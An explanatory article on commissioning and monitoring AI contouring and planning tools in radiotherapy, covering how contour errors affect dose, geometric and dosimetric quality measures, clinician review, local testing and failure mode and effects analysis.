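# AI tools in radiation oncology: local commissioning, surveillance after go-live and override handling

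## Where AI tools enter radiotherapy and why hospitals test them

Radiotherapy treats cancer with ionising radiation, usually X-rays from a linear accelerator, a machine that rotates around the patient to deliver beams from many angles. About half of all people with cancer receive it at some point (Buchner, Osuala and colleagues, 2026, *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy*). Radiation harms healthy tissue as well as tumours, so staff plan each treatment on scans of the patient. They outline the tumour and the organs around it, work out a pattern of beams, check the plan and deliver it, usually over several sessions. Software trained on data from earlier patients now does part of this work. Before a hospital lets such a tool affect patients, staff commission it by testing it, mainly on scans from their own department, and deciding whether it is safe and useful for stated purposes.

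The most common tool is auto-contouring, which automatically outlines organs or tumours on a scan. In 2025, 81% of UK cancer centres used AI to plan radiotherapy, and 76% of those said it reduced their workload, according to a Royal College of Radiologists census summarised in *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*. In German-speaking countries, about two thirds of the 163 people who completed the survey in *Contouring in transition* used auto-contouring routinely, though people interested in the software may have been more likely to respond.

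### One patient's path through the department

Radiotherapy for a lung tumour begins with a planning scan, normally computed tomography (CT). Therapeutic radiographers (radiation therapists in the United States), who also run the treatment machine, take the scan with the patient in the position she will hold at every session. The planning software needs CT because the brightness of each point can be converted into tissue density, which determines how much radiation the body absorbs. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) shows soft tissue better but doesn't measure density directly. Synthetic CT tools therefore use a trained model to turn an MRI scan, or a lower-quality scan from the treatment machine, into an image with CT values. Other models align several scans of one patient (image registration) or improve image quality. Duke and Papanikolaou (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiation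 therapy*, found that some image registration tools were already in clinical use, while the new methods for reconstructing images were still under investigation.

Contouring comes next. The oncologist outlines the target volume, the region that should receive the prescribed dose, starting with the visible tumour, or gross tumour volume. Adding the surrounding tissue that may hide disease too small to see gives the clinical target volume. A further margin, often of several millimetres, allows for movement and small daily differences in the patient's position, and gives the planning target volume. Contouring also covers the organs at risk, the healthy organs whose dose the plan has to limit, which for this patient include the lungs, heart, oesophagus and spinal cord. In many departments a dosimetrist, a specialist in treatment planning, outlines these organs and the oncologist reviews the outlines.

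Some of these outlines can be drawn more directly from the scan than others. As Buchner and colleagues explain, most organs at risk are visible and have fairly clear borders. A tumour is also visible, but its edge is often ambiguous. No scan shows the clinical target volume, which the oncologist infers from the tumour's biology, its stage, the likely routes of spread through the lymphatic system and any earlier surgery. AI has therefore advanced furthest with organs. The first commercial tools, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began to clear in 2008, relied on atlases. The software warps scans of earlier patients to fit the new one and transfers their outlines. Deep learning tools followed in 2018. They use a neural network, trained on many outlined scans, to label every voxel (a small cube of the scan) as inside or outside a structure. In comparative studies, their contours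 were more accurate than those from atlases and took less time to correct.

A dosimetrist or medical physicist then makes the treatment plan. The oncologist has prescribed a dose to the target in gray (Gy), the unit of absorbed dose. The protocol adds dose constraints for the organs, such as no more than 30% of the healthy lung receiving 20 Gy or more. An optimiser, a search program in the planning software, adjusts the beams to meet these goals as closely as it can. Knowledge-based planning tools use past plans to predict how much a plan can spare each organ in this patient, and newer neural networks predict the whole dose distribution. *AI‐assisted VMAT planning incorporating deep learning‐based dose prediction* describes such a tool for head and neck cancer. Making a plan took about 30 minutes, plus another 15 to 30 if the first attempt fell short, and the planner could step in during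 optimisation and the final dose calculation.

Several people check the result. A physicist reviews the plan and may recalculate the dose with separate software or deliver the plan to a detector. Colleagues peer-review the target contours. In *Radiotherapy target volume definition and peer review, second edition* (2022), the Royal College of Radiologists asks every department to do this systematically. The oncologist approves the plan. The use of AI in these checks is mostly experimental. Researchers have built models that predict which plans will fail measurement, so that physicists can examine those first.

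At each session, the radiographers position the patient, take images on the machine, compare them with the planning scan, move the couch to correct any shift and switch on the beam. AI can help find misalignments. One network that Duke and Papanikolaou cite reduced the average error in lining up vertebrae from 2.3 mm with manual methods to 0.6 mm. In daily adaptive radiotherapy, software also redraws the contours and recalculates the plan on that day's scan while the patient lies on the couch. Staff then have minutes to check work that would otherwise take hours or days.

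### How a wrong outline becomes a wrong dose

The optimiser uses the outlined structures to score each candidate plan. It adds up penalties, such as one for every target voxel that receives too little dose and one for every spinal cord voxel that receives too much, and searches for the beam settings with the lowest total. A plan can therefore underdose tumour outside the target contour without penalty, and any spinal cord that nobody has outlined is protected only by whatever general limit the planner has set for normal tissue.

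An organ contour that is too small or too large can harm the patient. If it is too small, the plan spares the organ less than it should and side effects become more likely. If it is too large, the optimiser protects tissue that needs no protection and may reduce the dose to the tumour to do so, as the Royal College of Radiologists' *Guidance on auto-contouring in radiotherapy* (2024) points out. An oversized contour can also make a bad plan look acceptable. Suppose a patient's healthy lungs measure 3,000 cm³ and 960 cm³ of that, or 32%, receives 20 Gy or more. The plan fails the 30% constraint. If the contour wrongly includes another 300 cm³ of tissue that receives little dose, the figure falls to 29% and the plan passes, even though the dose to the lungs is unchanged.

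A contour error is part of the treatment plan, so it recurs in the same place at every session and its effect accumulates. If the prescription is 60 Gy in 30 sessions of 2 Gy, and a strip of tumour outside the contour receives only 1.6 Gy each time, the strip receives 48 Gy in total. By contrast, day-to-day errors in the patient's position partly cancel out over a course of treatment, because a patient who lies slightly too far left on Monday may lie slightly too far right on Tuesday.

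How much a contour error matters depends on where it is. The Royal College of Radiologists advises reviewers to concentrate on places where the dose falls off steeply, since an error elsewhere is less likely to have clinical consequences. Precision matters most in stereotactic treatment, which delivers a high dose in very few sessions. Daily imaging has also allowed departments to shrink their margins, which used to be wide enough to absorb some contouring errors.

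A case in the UK Health Security Agency's *Triannual RTE analysis and learning report issue 43* (2024) shows how such an error can pass several checks. A clinician, not an AI tool, mistakenly added an extra 5 mm around the target while outlining a lung tumour for stereotactic treatment of 60 Gy in eight sessions. (On a sphere 3 cm across, an extra 5 mm all round more than doubles the volume.) At peer review that afternoon, a second clinician thought the target large but approved it. The person who checked the plan also found it slightly generous, and noted a comment about artefacts on the scan. On the first day of treatment the radiographers queried it, and the planning team told them that such contours sometimes look that way. None of these doubts led to a proper investigation. The team found the mistake only after the second session, when they went back to the original data, and by then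 three organs at risk had received unnecessary dose.

Nobody knows how common such errors are, because reporting is voluntary and errors that go unnoticed are not reported. Between December 2025 and March 2026, outlining of targets and organs was the primary code in 94 of 4,277 radiotherapy event reports from UK providers, about 2%, according to the UK Health Security Agency's *Triannual RTE analysis and learning report issue 49*.

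### What a trained model changes

Hospitals tested radiotherapy equipment long before AI. When a new linear accelerator arrives, medical physicists confirm that it meets its specification. They measure its beams, typically in a tank of water, at many depths and beam sizes, and enter the measurements into the planning software. They then compare the software's calculated doses with measured doses, first for simple beams and later for complete plans. Afterwards, they regularly check that the machine still performs within tolerance, with some checks done daily and others once a year. The method works because dose varies smoothly with depth and beam size, so good agreement at the measured points suggests that the calculations are also accurate between them. A fault in the beam data also tends to affect every plan that uses the beam, which gives staff many chances to find it.

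A physicist has much less to check a trained model against, because its behaviour comes from the scans and contours in its training data and no physical law determines the correct outline of an oesophagus. Success on one patient is also weaker evidence that the model will succeed on the next. For this reason, the Royal College of Radiologists separates two kinds of error. A model may draw a particular organ badly in most patients, which commissioning will usually reveal. It may also draw the organ well in nearly everyone but get it clinically wrong in one patient, or on a few slices of one scan. A small test can easily miss the second kind. If a model fails on one patient in a hundred, a test on 20 patients has an 82% chance of including no failures. Average scores also do little to reveal these errors, because a single useless contour hardly changes the mean of any agreement measure.

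Some kinds of failure are predictable. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* (2026), a review by American researchers, lists anatomy that training data may lack: changes after surgery, metal implants, or the gel spacers that push the rectum away from the prostate. It also reports gross errors, with contours in the wrong part of the body. Planning models often reproduce the preferences of the hospital whose plans trained them, which may not be best for a patient elsewhere. Clinicians review the output, but some errors are hard to see because automatic contours tend to be smooth and plausible in shape. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output despite evidence against it, also makes reviewers less likely to catch errors.

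The Royal College of Radiologists says the scans used to train a model should match its intended use in contouring protocol, type of scan, patient position and kind of patient. It suggests that departments ask vendors for this information, though they may not get it. Seven of the healthcare AI products examined in *A trustworthy AI reality-check* had no public information about their training data, and documentation for only two named the manufacturer of the scanners behind the training images. Those were not radiotherapy products, but the college also lists unknown training data as a drawback of commercial contouring systems. In *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026), the college called on vendors to give hospitals a summary of each model's training data and limitations.

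### Why clearance does not settle local performance

Regulatory clearance allows a company to sell a product for a stated purpose. In the United States, most radiotherapy AI reaches the market through the FDA's 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show that the product is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, or through the De Novo route for new kinds of device. Neither route involves testing the product in each hospital that buys it. In *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu (2025) report a lack of evidence that cleared devices work equally well across clinical settings. They studied radiology devices, so their finding applies to radiotherapy only by analogy.

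In September 2023 Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service on treatments and technologies, allowed the use of nine contouring products while researchers gather more evidence. Its guidance, *Artificial intelligence technologies to aid contouring for radiotherapy treatment planning*, requires a healthcare professional to review the contours.

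Commissioning tests how the product performs in one department. The same commercial system can do well in one centre and worse in another because scanners, scan settings and patients differ. For example, one hospital may treat more people with hip implants or previous surgery. Contouring habits also differ. Buchner and colleagues cite national reviews that found marked disagreement between centres over clinical target volumes.

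The same organ name can refer to different contours in different protocols. In cervical cancer, researchers in the INTERLACE trial outlined the whole abdominal cavity to measure dose to the bowel, while those in the EMBRACE II study outlined the individual loops. Each definition has its own dose limits. If a model is trained on one definition and a department uses the other, the contours could be accurate, but the resulting bowel dose couldn't be meaningfully compared with the department's limit. Similarly, the heart contour for stereotactic lung treatment in the UK includes the pulmonary artery, but the one for conventional treatment of the oesophagus does not. The right definition depends on the local protocol, so no regulator can choose one for every hospital.

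A good result at commissioning may not last, because scanners, patients and software versions change. The Royal College of Radiologists likens continued monitoring to the MOT, Britain's yearly roadworthiness test for cars, in *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026). Departments therefore work in a cycle. They set the scope of use, a written list of the structures, scans and patients for which they allow the tool, and test it on local cases within that scope. After go-live, when the tool's output first enters the treatment of real patients, a clinician checks every case and is responsible for what they approve. Staff record overrides, meaning every correction, rejection or replacement of an output, and check those records and repeated tests for signs of change. When they find one, they look for the cause, restrict or suspend the tool if patients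 could be at risk, and test it again before returning it to full use.

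## Measuring the quality of contours and treatment plans

To decide whether an automatic contour is good enough, staff compare it with a reference contour, drawn by one expert or agreed on by several, and calculate the difference in shape or dose. They may also ask clinicians to rate the contour, or time how long it takes to correct. These methods can give conflicting results for the same contour because each measures something different.

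### Four measures of shape

The most common measure is the Dice coefficient, which compares volumes. If A is the automatic contour and R the reference,

Dice = 2 × V(A ∩ R) / (V(A) + V(R))

where V is volume and A ∩ R is the region inside both contours. The value is 1 when the two coincide and 0 when they do not overlap. Dice is easy to calculate and quickly exposes a contour in the wrong part of the body. It doesn't show where an error lies, and a contour that is too small can have the same value as one that is too large, as *From Vision to Context* (2026), a review of target contouring models, points out.

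Nikolov, Blackwell and colleagues (2018), in *Deep learning to achieve clinically applicable segmentation of head and neck anatomy*, introduced a measure closer to the reviewer's task, which is to redraw the parts of an outline that are too far out. Surface Dice is the share of the two surfaces that lies within a stated tolerance, τ, of the other:

Surface Dice at τ = (area of A's surface within τ of R's + area of R's surface within τ of A's) / (total area of both surfaces)

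A surface Dice of 0.95 means that about 95% of the surface is acceptable and 5% needs correction. Surface Dice detects moderate errors spread over much of an organ, which may barely affect ordinary Dice. Errors smaller than the tolerance don't count, and larger errors all count the same, whether they are 4 mm or 40 mm. A surface Dice value therefore means little unless the tolerance is stated. The result also depends on how the software estimates surface area. Nikolov and colleagues warn that counting surface voxels, a common shortcut, can cause substantial systematic errors.

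The Hausdorff distance is in millimetres. For every point on each surface, the software finds the distance to the nearest point on the other surface. The largest of these distances is the Hausdorff distance, and the 95th-percentile version, HD95, leaves out the most extreme 5%:

HD95 = 95th percentile of all nearest distances, from A to R and from R to A

The maximum distance can depend on a single stray point. *Novel Autosegmentation Spatial Similarity Metrics Capture the Time Required to Correct Segmentations* (Kiser, Barman and colleagues, 2021) reports a median maximum of 54 mm and a median HD95 of 9 mm across 329 chest scans. HD95 reveals large displacements well, but it doesn't show how much of the outline is wrong, and it can miss a serious local error. On a sphere of 30 mm radius, 5% of the surface is a round patch about 26 mm across, and the contour there could be out by any distance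 without much effect on HD95. Some researchers calculate the distance slice by slice and average the results, so values from different papers may not be comparable.

Vaassen, Hazelaar and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of measures for assessing time-saving of automatic organ-at-risk segmentation in radiotherapy*, proposed added path length, the amount of new outline that an editor has to draw:

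Added path length = length of R's outline, over all slices, that does not coincide with A's outline

Added path length is measured in pixels or centimetres. A shift of 2 mm adds as much path as a shift of 20 mm, and a large organ can have a long added path even if most of its contour is correct. Surplus slices add nothing, since an editor can delete them without drawing. Unlike the other three measures, it changes if the two contours swap roles, so someone has to decide which contour is the standard.

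### The same error on a large and a small organ

Suppose a tool outlines a spherical organ of radius r, in millimetres, and places the contour 1 mm too far out all round. The reference lies entirely inside the automatic contour, so the overlap is the volume of the reference. The constant in the formula for a sphere's volume cancels, which leaves

Dice = 2r³ / (r³ + (r + 1)³)

For a radius of 30 mm this is 54,000 / 56,791, or 0.95. For a radius of 3 mm it is 54 / 91, or 0.59.

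| Measure | 30 mm radius | 3 mm radius |
|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| Surface Dice, 3 mm tolerance | 1 | 1 |
| Surface Dice, no tolerance | 0 | 0 |
| HD95 | 1 mm | 1 mm |
| Added path length, slices 3 mm apart, no tolerance | about 3 m | about 3 cm |

A single Dice threshold would therefore be much stricter for the small organ than for the large one. If a department required 0.8 for everything, the contour of the large sphere could be 4.3 mm too big all round and still pass. The contour of the small sphere would fail if it were more than 0.43 mm too big, less than half the width of a typical voxel. A single tolerance for surface Dice would instead be too lenient for small organs. At 3 mm, the contour of the small sphere could have twice the correct radius, and eight times the correct volume, and still score 1.

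Real organs span this range. The cochlea, the hearing organ of the inner ear, has a volume of about 65 mm³, a little over half that of the small sphere. Nikolov and colleagues compared radiographers' contours with a reference that an oncologist had checked. The radiographers' average Dice was 0.99 for the brain, 0.78 for the left cochlea and 0.66 for the left lacrimal (tear) gland. But their surface Dice for the left cochlea was 0.96. Nikolov and colleagues had set a separate tolerance for each organ, based on the distances between different oncologists' outlines.

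If the tolerance for surface Dice is too large, the score can hide edits that staff make. *Auditing the clinical usage of deep-learning based organ-at-risk auto-segmentation in radiotherapy* (Mason, Doherty and colleagues, 2025) used a 3 mm tolerance for every organ. The average surface Dice between automatic and approved contours was 1.00 for the chest wall, the eyeball and the lens, although staff had edited 69%, 56% and 29% of those contours, respectively. By contrast, a spinal cord contour that stops several slices early scores badly on surface Dice, even if the missing part is far from the treated area.

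### From shape to dose

A dosimetric comparison measures how a contour error affects the treatment plan. It uses the dose-volume histogram, a curve showing the share of a structure that receives at least a given dose. Most constraints are points on this curve. The lung limit in the earlier example applies to V20, the share of the organ receiving 20 Gy or more. Other constraints limit the mean dose or the near-maximum dose, such as the dose to the hottest 0.03 cm³.

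The planner first makes a plan using the automatic contours. The software then places the reference contours on the same dose distribution and recalculates the histograms. If the lung dose is within its limit on the automatic contour but exceeds it on the reference contour, the contour error has hidden the breach. The dose inside the reference target shows whether the plan underdoses tumour that the automatic contour left out. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a fuller version, in which staff make separate plans from manual, unedited and edited contours and then evaluate each plan against every set of contours.

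Suppose the dose beside a target falls by 3 Gy per millimetre towards the spinal cord, which has a limit of 45 Gy. On three slices out of a hundred, the edge of the automatic cord contour lies 2 mm too far from the target. The plan gives 44 Gy at that edge and passes, but the real edge of the cord receives about 50 Gy. Dice stays above 0.99 because so little of the volume is wrong. Now suppose a kidney contour extends 15 mm too far, into tissue that receives 1 Gy. If the kidney receives 2 Gy on average, the reported mean will be between 1 and 2 Gy, far below any relevant limit, so this larger error is harmless in this plan.

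Hospital data show the same pattern. *Clinical evaluation and regression test of a commercial deep‐learning auto‐segmentation model* found that high Dice scores usually went with small differences in dose. The exceptions were serial organs, such as the spinal cord, where modest contour errors changed the maximum dose considerably if the organ lay in a steep dose gradient. The maximum matters in these organs because damage at one point can disable everything beyond it. Doses to parallel organs, such as the liver and kidneys, which keep working if enough of their tissue is spared, changed little. However, Buchner and colleagues cite an analysis of the algorithms entered in HaN-Seg, a head and neck contouring competition, which found no clear correlation between geometric accuracy and compliance with dose constraints.

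A dosimetric result applies only to the plan that produced it. A kidney contouring error that did not matter in one plan would matter if the next patient's tumour lay beside the kidney. Dosimetric comparison also depends on the quality of the reference contours. It takes time, which may be why researchers often leave it out. None of the 13 studies in *From Vision to Context* assessed dose.

Departments can use the same dose measures to compare an automatic treatment plan with the one staff made for the same patient. They check how much of the target receives the prescribed dose, how much dose each organ receives and how complex the beams are. But the clinical plan is not necessarily better. In *Learning the Dose Manifold* (2026), experts who did not know the source of each plan judged that 14 of 15 automatic plans needed no editing, compared with 1 of the 15 plans the hospital had delivered.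 At least one reviewer wanted to replan four of the delivered cases. This is weak evidence that the automatic plans were better, because there were only 15 pairs and the reviewers disagreed about most of the delivered plans. The result does show why similarity to past plans is a poor measure of quality, since a tool that improved on them would score lower.

### Clinician ratings and blinded comparison

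Clinicians usually rate contours on a Likert scale, a series of ordered grades. *Clinical feasibility of Ethos auto-segmentation for adaptive whole-breast cancer treatment* used four grades: no correction needed, minor corrections (up to 25% of the structure's volume), major corrections (more than 25%) and not usable. Such definitions make ratings more consistent, but the volume corrected is an imperfect guide to an error's importance, since the cord error described above would count as minor.

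Ratings can reveal problems that shape measures miss. In *The illusory correlation between geometrical similarity and physician satisfaction in heart auto‐segmentation*, Lee, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested two models on 30 patients with breast cancer. One was a standard commercial model, and the other had been trained on 50 patients from the authors' hospital. Their average Dice values were almost identical, at 0.948 and 0.954, but an oncologist at the hospital would have used only 1 of the commercial model's 30 contours without editing, compared with 24 of the local model's. Errors at the top and bottom of the heart affected acceptance particularly strongly but barely changed the overlap. The reviewers judged the contours against the hospital's own protocol, which favoured the local model, and they applied it differently. An oncologist from another hospital accepted 17 of the local model's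 contours, and a medical physicist accepted 26.

Clinicians' judgements of contours sometimes differ from the quantitative scores. In *Clinical evaluation of novel deep learning‐based auto‐segmentation software*, reviewers passed some oesophagus and bladder contours with poor scores, partly because missing slices at the end of an organ are easy to add. They also failed a lung contour with good scores in a patient whose lung had partly collapsed.

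Reviewers who know that a computer drew a contour may judge it more harshly or trust it too much. In a blinded comparison, they see unlabelled manual and automatic contours and say which they prefer. They may also guess the source of each contour, which researchers call a Turing test. If they are right only half the time, they can't distinguish the two by appearance. This doesn't show that either contour is correct, because a plausible contour of the wrong structure could also pass.

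Blinding also does not reduce anchoring, in which a contour already on the screen influences the reviewer's judgement. The Royal College of Radiologists notes that someone who draws the organ before seeing the automatic contour might rate that contour differently. Staff can also insert deliberate errors among the test cases to test whether reviewers notice them.

### Timing studies and what predicts editing time

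Timing studies compare how long staff take to contour by hand with how long they take to check and correct automatic contours. The saving depends on which steps are timed. In *AI-Based Dose Compliance of Secondary Organs at Risk*, outlining ten head and neck organs took an average of 21.2 minutes by hand and 20 seconds with the software, a saving of 98%. Including the checking and adjustment needed to make the contours fit for use, the automatic route took 9.25 minutes, a saving of 56%.

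The time saved also depends on who does the contouring. Among five oncologists in *Clinical validation of an automatic atlas‐based segmentation tool*, it ranged from 34% to 55%. Working conditions in a study may also be unusually good. Observers in *Clinical evaluation of deep learning and atlas‐based auto‐segmentation* timed themselves in a setting free of distractions, which few busy departments can offer. A short editing time can also mean that the reviewer trusted the software too much.

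Averages can hide contours that save no time. In *A clinical evaluation of the performance of five commercial artificial intelligence contouring systems*, corrections took from no time for a lens to 206 seconds for the bowel, about as long as drawing the bowel by hand. In the worst case recorded by Vaassen and colleagues, correcting an atlas-based contour took more than four times as long as drawing it from scratch.

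Timing every contour is laborious, so researchers have looked for a geometric measure to use instead. Vaassen and colleagues used 235 automatic contours of chest organs from 20 patients with lung cancer. Kiser and colleagues used their 329 scans, in which the task was to outline the whole space the lungs normally fill. Both groups compared each automatic contour with its corrected version and calculated how closely each measure correlated with editing time. A correlation of 1 or −1 is perfect, and 0 means no relationship.

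| Measure | Editing time, Vaassen and colleagues | Share of time saved, Vaassen and colleagues | Editing time, Kiser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added path length | 0.87 | −0.38 | 0.69 |
| Surface Dice, no tolerance | −0.69 | 0.57 | −0.48 |
| Hausdorff distance | 0.64 (average over slices) | −0.64 | 0.20 (HD95) |
| Dice | −0.32 | 0.44 | −0.25 |

Added path length was the best guide to editing time in both studies, and Dice was a poor one. Two hearts from the Dutch study both had a Dice value of 0.94, but one needed 678 cm of new outline and took 3.6 minutes to correct, saving 6% of the manual time. The other needed 409 cm and took 3.1 minutes, saving 20%. The heart that took longer had the smaller Hausdorff distance, because its errors were shallower but more widespread.

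Added path length was the worst predictor of the percentage of time saved. A large organ can need a lot of correction and still be much quicker to edit than to draw, so a department that wants to forecast savings shouldn't rely on path length alone. How well surface Dice tracks editing time also depends on the tolerance. When Kiser and colleagues allowed 4 mm, the correlation weakened from −0.48 to −0.23, no better than ordinary Dice.

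During commissioning, staff often have an independent manual contour but no corrected version of the automatic one. Vaassen and colleagues repeated their analysis for this situation, ignoring differences of up to 1 mm, and added path length still had a correlation of 0.81 with editing time. They suggest that a department time the editing for 5 to 10 patients and use the local relationship between path length and minutes to estimate the time for a larger group. Local timing is sensible because the evidence is narrow. Both studies concerned the chest, and each timed only one person's editing. The first used a technician who knew they were being timed, and the second used a medical student. The drawing tools also matter, because added path length assumes that people correct contours by drawing lines, and many use a brush.

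### The uncertain reference and the range between observers

All these comparisons treat the reference contour as correct, but nobody knows the true outline. According to *Clinical adoption of deep learning target auto-segmentation for radiation therapy*, the reference in most studies comes from one or two oncologists. A consensus of several is more reliable but takes more work.

van der Veen, Gulyban and colleagues (2021), in *Interobserver variability in organ at risk delineation in head and neck cancer*, measured how much experts differ. They asked specialists from Belgian radiotherapy centres to outline organs in the same five patients, and 14 took part. Compared with a common reference, the median Dice was 0.90 for the jawbone and 0.38 for the right cochlea. Median HD95 ranged from about 3 mm for the salivary glands under the jaw to 14.5 mm for the oral cavity. The reference was itself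 the output of an AI tool, which the researchers had checked and corrected, so these figures describe distance from one interpretation of the guidelines.

Variation between clinicians is a fairer standard for the tool than perfect agreement. Several clinicians independently outline the organs on scans of the same local patients, and staff calculate how much the contours differ for each organ. Staff then compare the tool's contours with the clinicians' contours. If the tool differs from the clinicians no more than they differ from one another, its contours are within the range of current practice. Having one clinician repeat some cases weeks later shows how much of the variation comes from a single person's inconsistency.

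Comparing a model's scores with human scores can change which result looks better. In the study by Nikolov and colleagues, the model's average Dice was 0.79 for the brainstem and 0.62 for the left lacrimal gland, so the brainstem looks like the better result. But the radiographers scored 0.90 and 0.66, which means the model was close to human performance on the gland and well short of it on the brainstem.

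Observer variation is a poor standard if it includes mistakes. Some of the Belgian oncologists included the surrounding bone when they outlined the cochlea, two misplaced the cochlea in one patient each, and two drew the spinal canal instead of the spinal cord. A tool could be badly wrong and still fall within the range these mistakes produce. Oncologists who followed the international guidelines were closer to the reference, so a department should agree on its protocol and correct obvious errors before it measures the variation.

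The clinicians should also draw these contours from scratch. In *Comprehensive clinical evaluation of deep learning-based auto-segmentation for radiotherapy*, oncologists from other hospitals outlined organs and targets for cervical cancer with and without automatic contours to start from. When they started from automatic contours, average Dice against the original manual contours rose from 0.76 to 0.82, and the results varied less. This could reflect better consistency or anchoring to the automatic contours. If the reference began as an automatic contour, the tool that drew it would have an unfair advantage.

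## Setting the permitted use and testing on local patients

To commission a tool, a department states what it wants the tool to do, looks for ways it could harm a patient, tests it on scans from its own hospital, and then lists in writing what staff may use it for. The Royal College of Radiologists recommends sharing this work among oncologists, physicists, dosimetrists, radiographers, and IT and information governance staff, because the tool has to work safely with the department's other systems and routines. The college asks for the same rigour whether a department buys a product, adopts free open-source software or builds its own.

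### Stating the intended use

The permitted-use statement lists the structures, scans, patients and treatments, and the people who will correct and approve the contours. For example, a department might want a tool to outline the heart, lungs, oesophagus and spinal canal on planning CT scans of adults having conventional radiotherapy for lung cancer. A dosimetrist would correct the contours and an oncologist would approve them.

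The expected benefit belongs in the statement too, because it determines which results matter. A department that wants to save time has to show that checking and correcting outlines takes less time than drawing them by hand. One that wants to outline more organs than its staff can manage now may not need to save time. The statement also determines how much testing is needed. The college counts test cases by clinical protocol, so a tool intended for five protocols needs at least 100 cases.

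### Comparing the maker's definitions with local protocols

Staff next compare the data and contouring rules behind the model with their own practice. This costs little and reveals many problems before anyone runs a test. The college's list of features to compare includes these:

| Feature | Possible differences |
|---|---|
| Patients | Adults or children; before or after surgery; with or without implants |
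| Preparation | Full or empty bladder; with or without contrast agent |
| Position | Face up or face down; with or without compression of the abdomen |
| Scan | CT or MRI; different scanner settings |
| Organ definition | Spinal cord or spinal canal |
| Treatment | Conventional or stereotactic, which can have different dose limits |

As with the bowel and the heart, "spinal cord" can refer to different contours. In the UK, stereotactic treatment of the spine uses a contour of the cord itself, drawn on MRI, while other stereotactic treatments use the spinal canal, the larger bony channel around it. *Clinical evaluation and regression test of a commercial deep‐learning auto‐segmentation model* explains that the structure labelled "SpinalCord" at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston is actually the canal. The tool tested there can draw both. When staff compared the tool's cord contour with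 their own "SpinalCord" contour, the scores were poor, and in one patient the maximum dose differed by 39% of the prescription. They attribute the largest differences to this difference in labelling.

A department can make these comparisons only if it knows how the developer trained the model. *AID-RT* (2026) provides a public template, called a model card, on which a developer records the data and methods behind a radiotherapy model. Staff can ask a vendor to complete it.

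*A joint ESTRO and AAPM guideline for development, clinical validation and reporting* (2024) gives them further grounds for asking. It comes from the European Society for Radiotherapy and Oncology (ESTRO) and the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM). Its 19 agreed statements, each graded as recommended or highly recommended, cover contouring, treatment planning, checks on delivery, adaptive treatment, the prediction of outcomes, and how developers should train, test and update models. Duke and Papanikolaou single out the recommendations on transparency, standardised reporting and making models available for others to verify. The guideline has not led to a standard commissioning procedure. More than two years after it appeared, the MD Anderson staff wrote that institutions were still following their own standards.

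### Scoring what could go wrong

Guidance on commissioning has mostly concentrated on faults in software, equipment and calculations, and has often left out risk assessment, as *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* points out. Many departments fill this gap with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). A team from several professions goes through the workflow step by step and lists the ways each step could fail. The team then gives every failure three scores from 1 to 10. Severity (S) is the harm it would cause, and occurrence (O) is how often it is likely to happen. Detectability (D) is how likely it is to reach the patient unnoticed, so a high score means that the failure is hard to detect. Multiplying the three gives the risk priority number:

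Risk priority number = S × O × D

Suppose a tool leaves out several slices of the spinal cord beside a tumour, and the reviewer approves the contour. The team scores severity at 9 because an overdose could paralyse the patient. It scores occurrence at 3 and detectability at 6, so the risk priority number is 9 × 3 × 6 = 162. If the team acts on anything above 125, it has to reduce this risk. Software that searches every contour for gaps might lower the detectability score to 2 and the risk priority number to 54.

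A trachea contour that usually runs a few slices too far might also score 54 (2 × 9 × 3), but it is a nuisance, whereas the other failure could paralyse a patient. A team should therefore look at every failure with a high severity score, whatever its risk priority number.

*Curbing the Errors From Automated Tools Based On An FMEA* (Nealon, Balter and colleagues, 2021) analysed the Radiation Planning Assistant before its clinical use. This web-based tool from MD Anderson contours and plans automatically. The full paper, *Using Failure Mode and Effects Analysis to Evaluate Risk*, appeared in 2022. The team needed twenty 90-minute meetings and identified 290 possible failures, of which 164 also occur in manual work and 126 were specific to the automated workflow. *Clinical adoption of deep learning target auto-segmentation for radiation therapy* reports that the largest group of failures concerned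 editing, reviewing and uploading contours.

Most of the high-risk failures came from automation bias or operator error. The team acted on the 21 failures that scored above 125 by removing unnecessary input from the user interface and improving the training on why users must review the output. The mean risk priority number then fell from 56.3 to 33.7 and the highest from 486 to 288, which is still more than twice the threshold.

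These scores are predictions, made before clinical use by a team that included the tool's developers. They show that experienced staff expected people to cause most of the serious risk, but they don't measure errors in treated patients. The Royal College of Radiologists therefore overstates the 2022 paper's findings when it cites the paper as having demonstrated that operator error is one of the biggest causes of error in clinical use of auto-contouring.

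European centres reached a similar view. In *Multicentre prospective risk analysis of a fully automated radiotherapy workflow*, De Kerf, Barragán-Montero and colleagues (2025) asked teams at eight centres to score the risks of an imaginary workflow in which people checked the result only at the end. To make the scores comparable, the researchers divided each one by the highest score from the same centre. The riskiest steps were the manual review, with an average maximum risk of 0.46 out of 1, and auto-contouring, with 0.44. The software linking the steps scored 0.07. Participants also worried about staff using the workflow on patients it was not intended for. The scoring template included failures from the analysis by Nealon and colleagues, so the two studies' findings are not fully independent.

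Scores varied substantially between the eight centres. *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment* acknowledges that FMEA is subjective because it reflects the team's experience and bias. A department can save time by starting from a published list of failures, but it should score them itself. It should also look for manual steps to remove. *Safety and efficiency of a fully automatic workflow for auto segmentation* describes a contouring workflow that needs no mouse clicks. Automating the workflow reduced the risk of eight failures, seven of which had severity scores of 7 or more.

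### Choosing the local cases

The Royal College of Radiologists asks for at least 20 local cases per clinical protocol, from patients whose scans the maker did not use to develop the model. The main text of its guidance uses the word "ideally", but the summary lists the number among the mandatory requirements. The guidance gives no calculation for the figure. *Royal College of Radiologists Guidance Statements on the Use of Auto-contouring* (Mackay, Banfill, Bernstein and co-authors, 2026) describes the recommendations as a consensus of national experts.

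The cases should represent the department's patients and deliberately include difficult ones. The college mentions very large and very small patients, previous surgery, metal implants, image artefacts and scans without contrast agent. A random sample may well contain none of these. If 2% of a department's patients have a hip replacement, 20 random cases have a 67% chance of including none. MD Anderson chose its cases at random, and its staff accept that they did not learn how the tool behaves on unusual anatomy.

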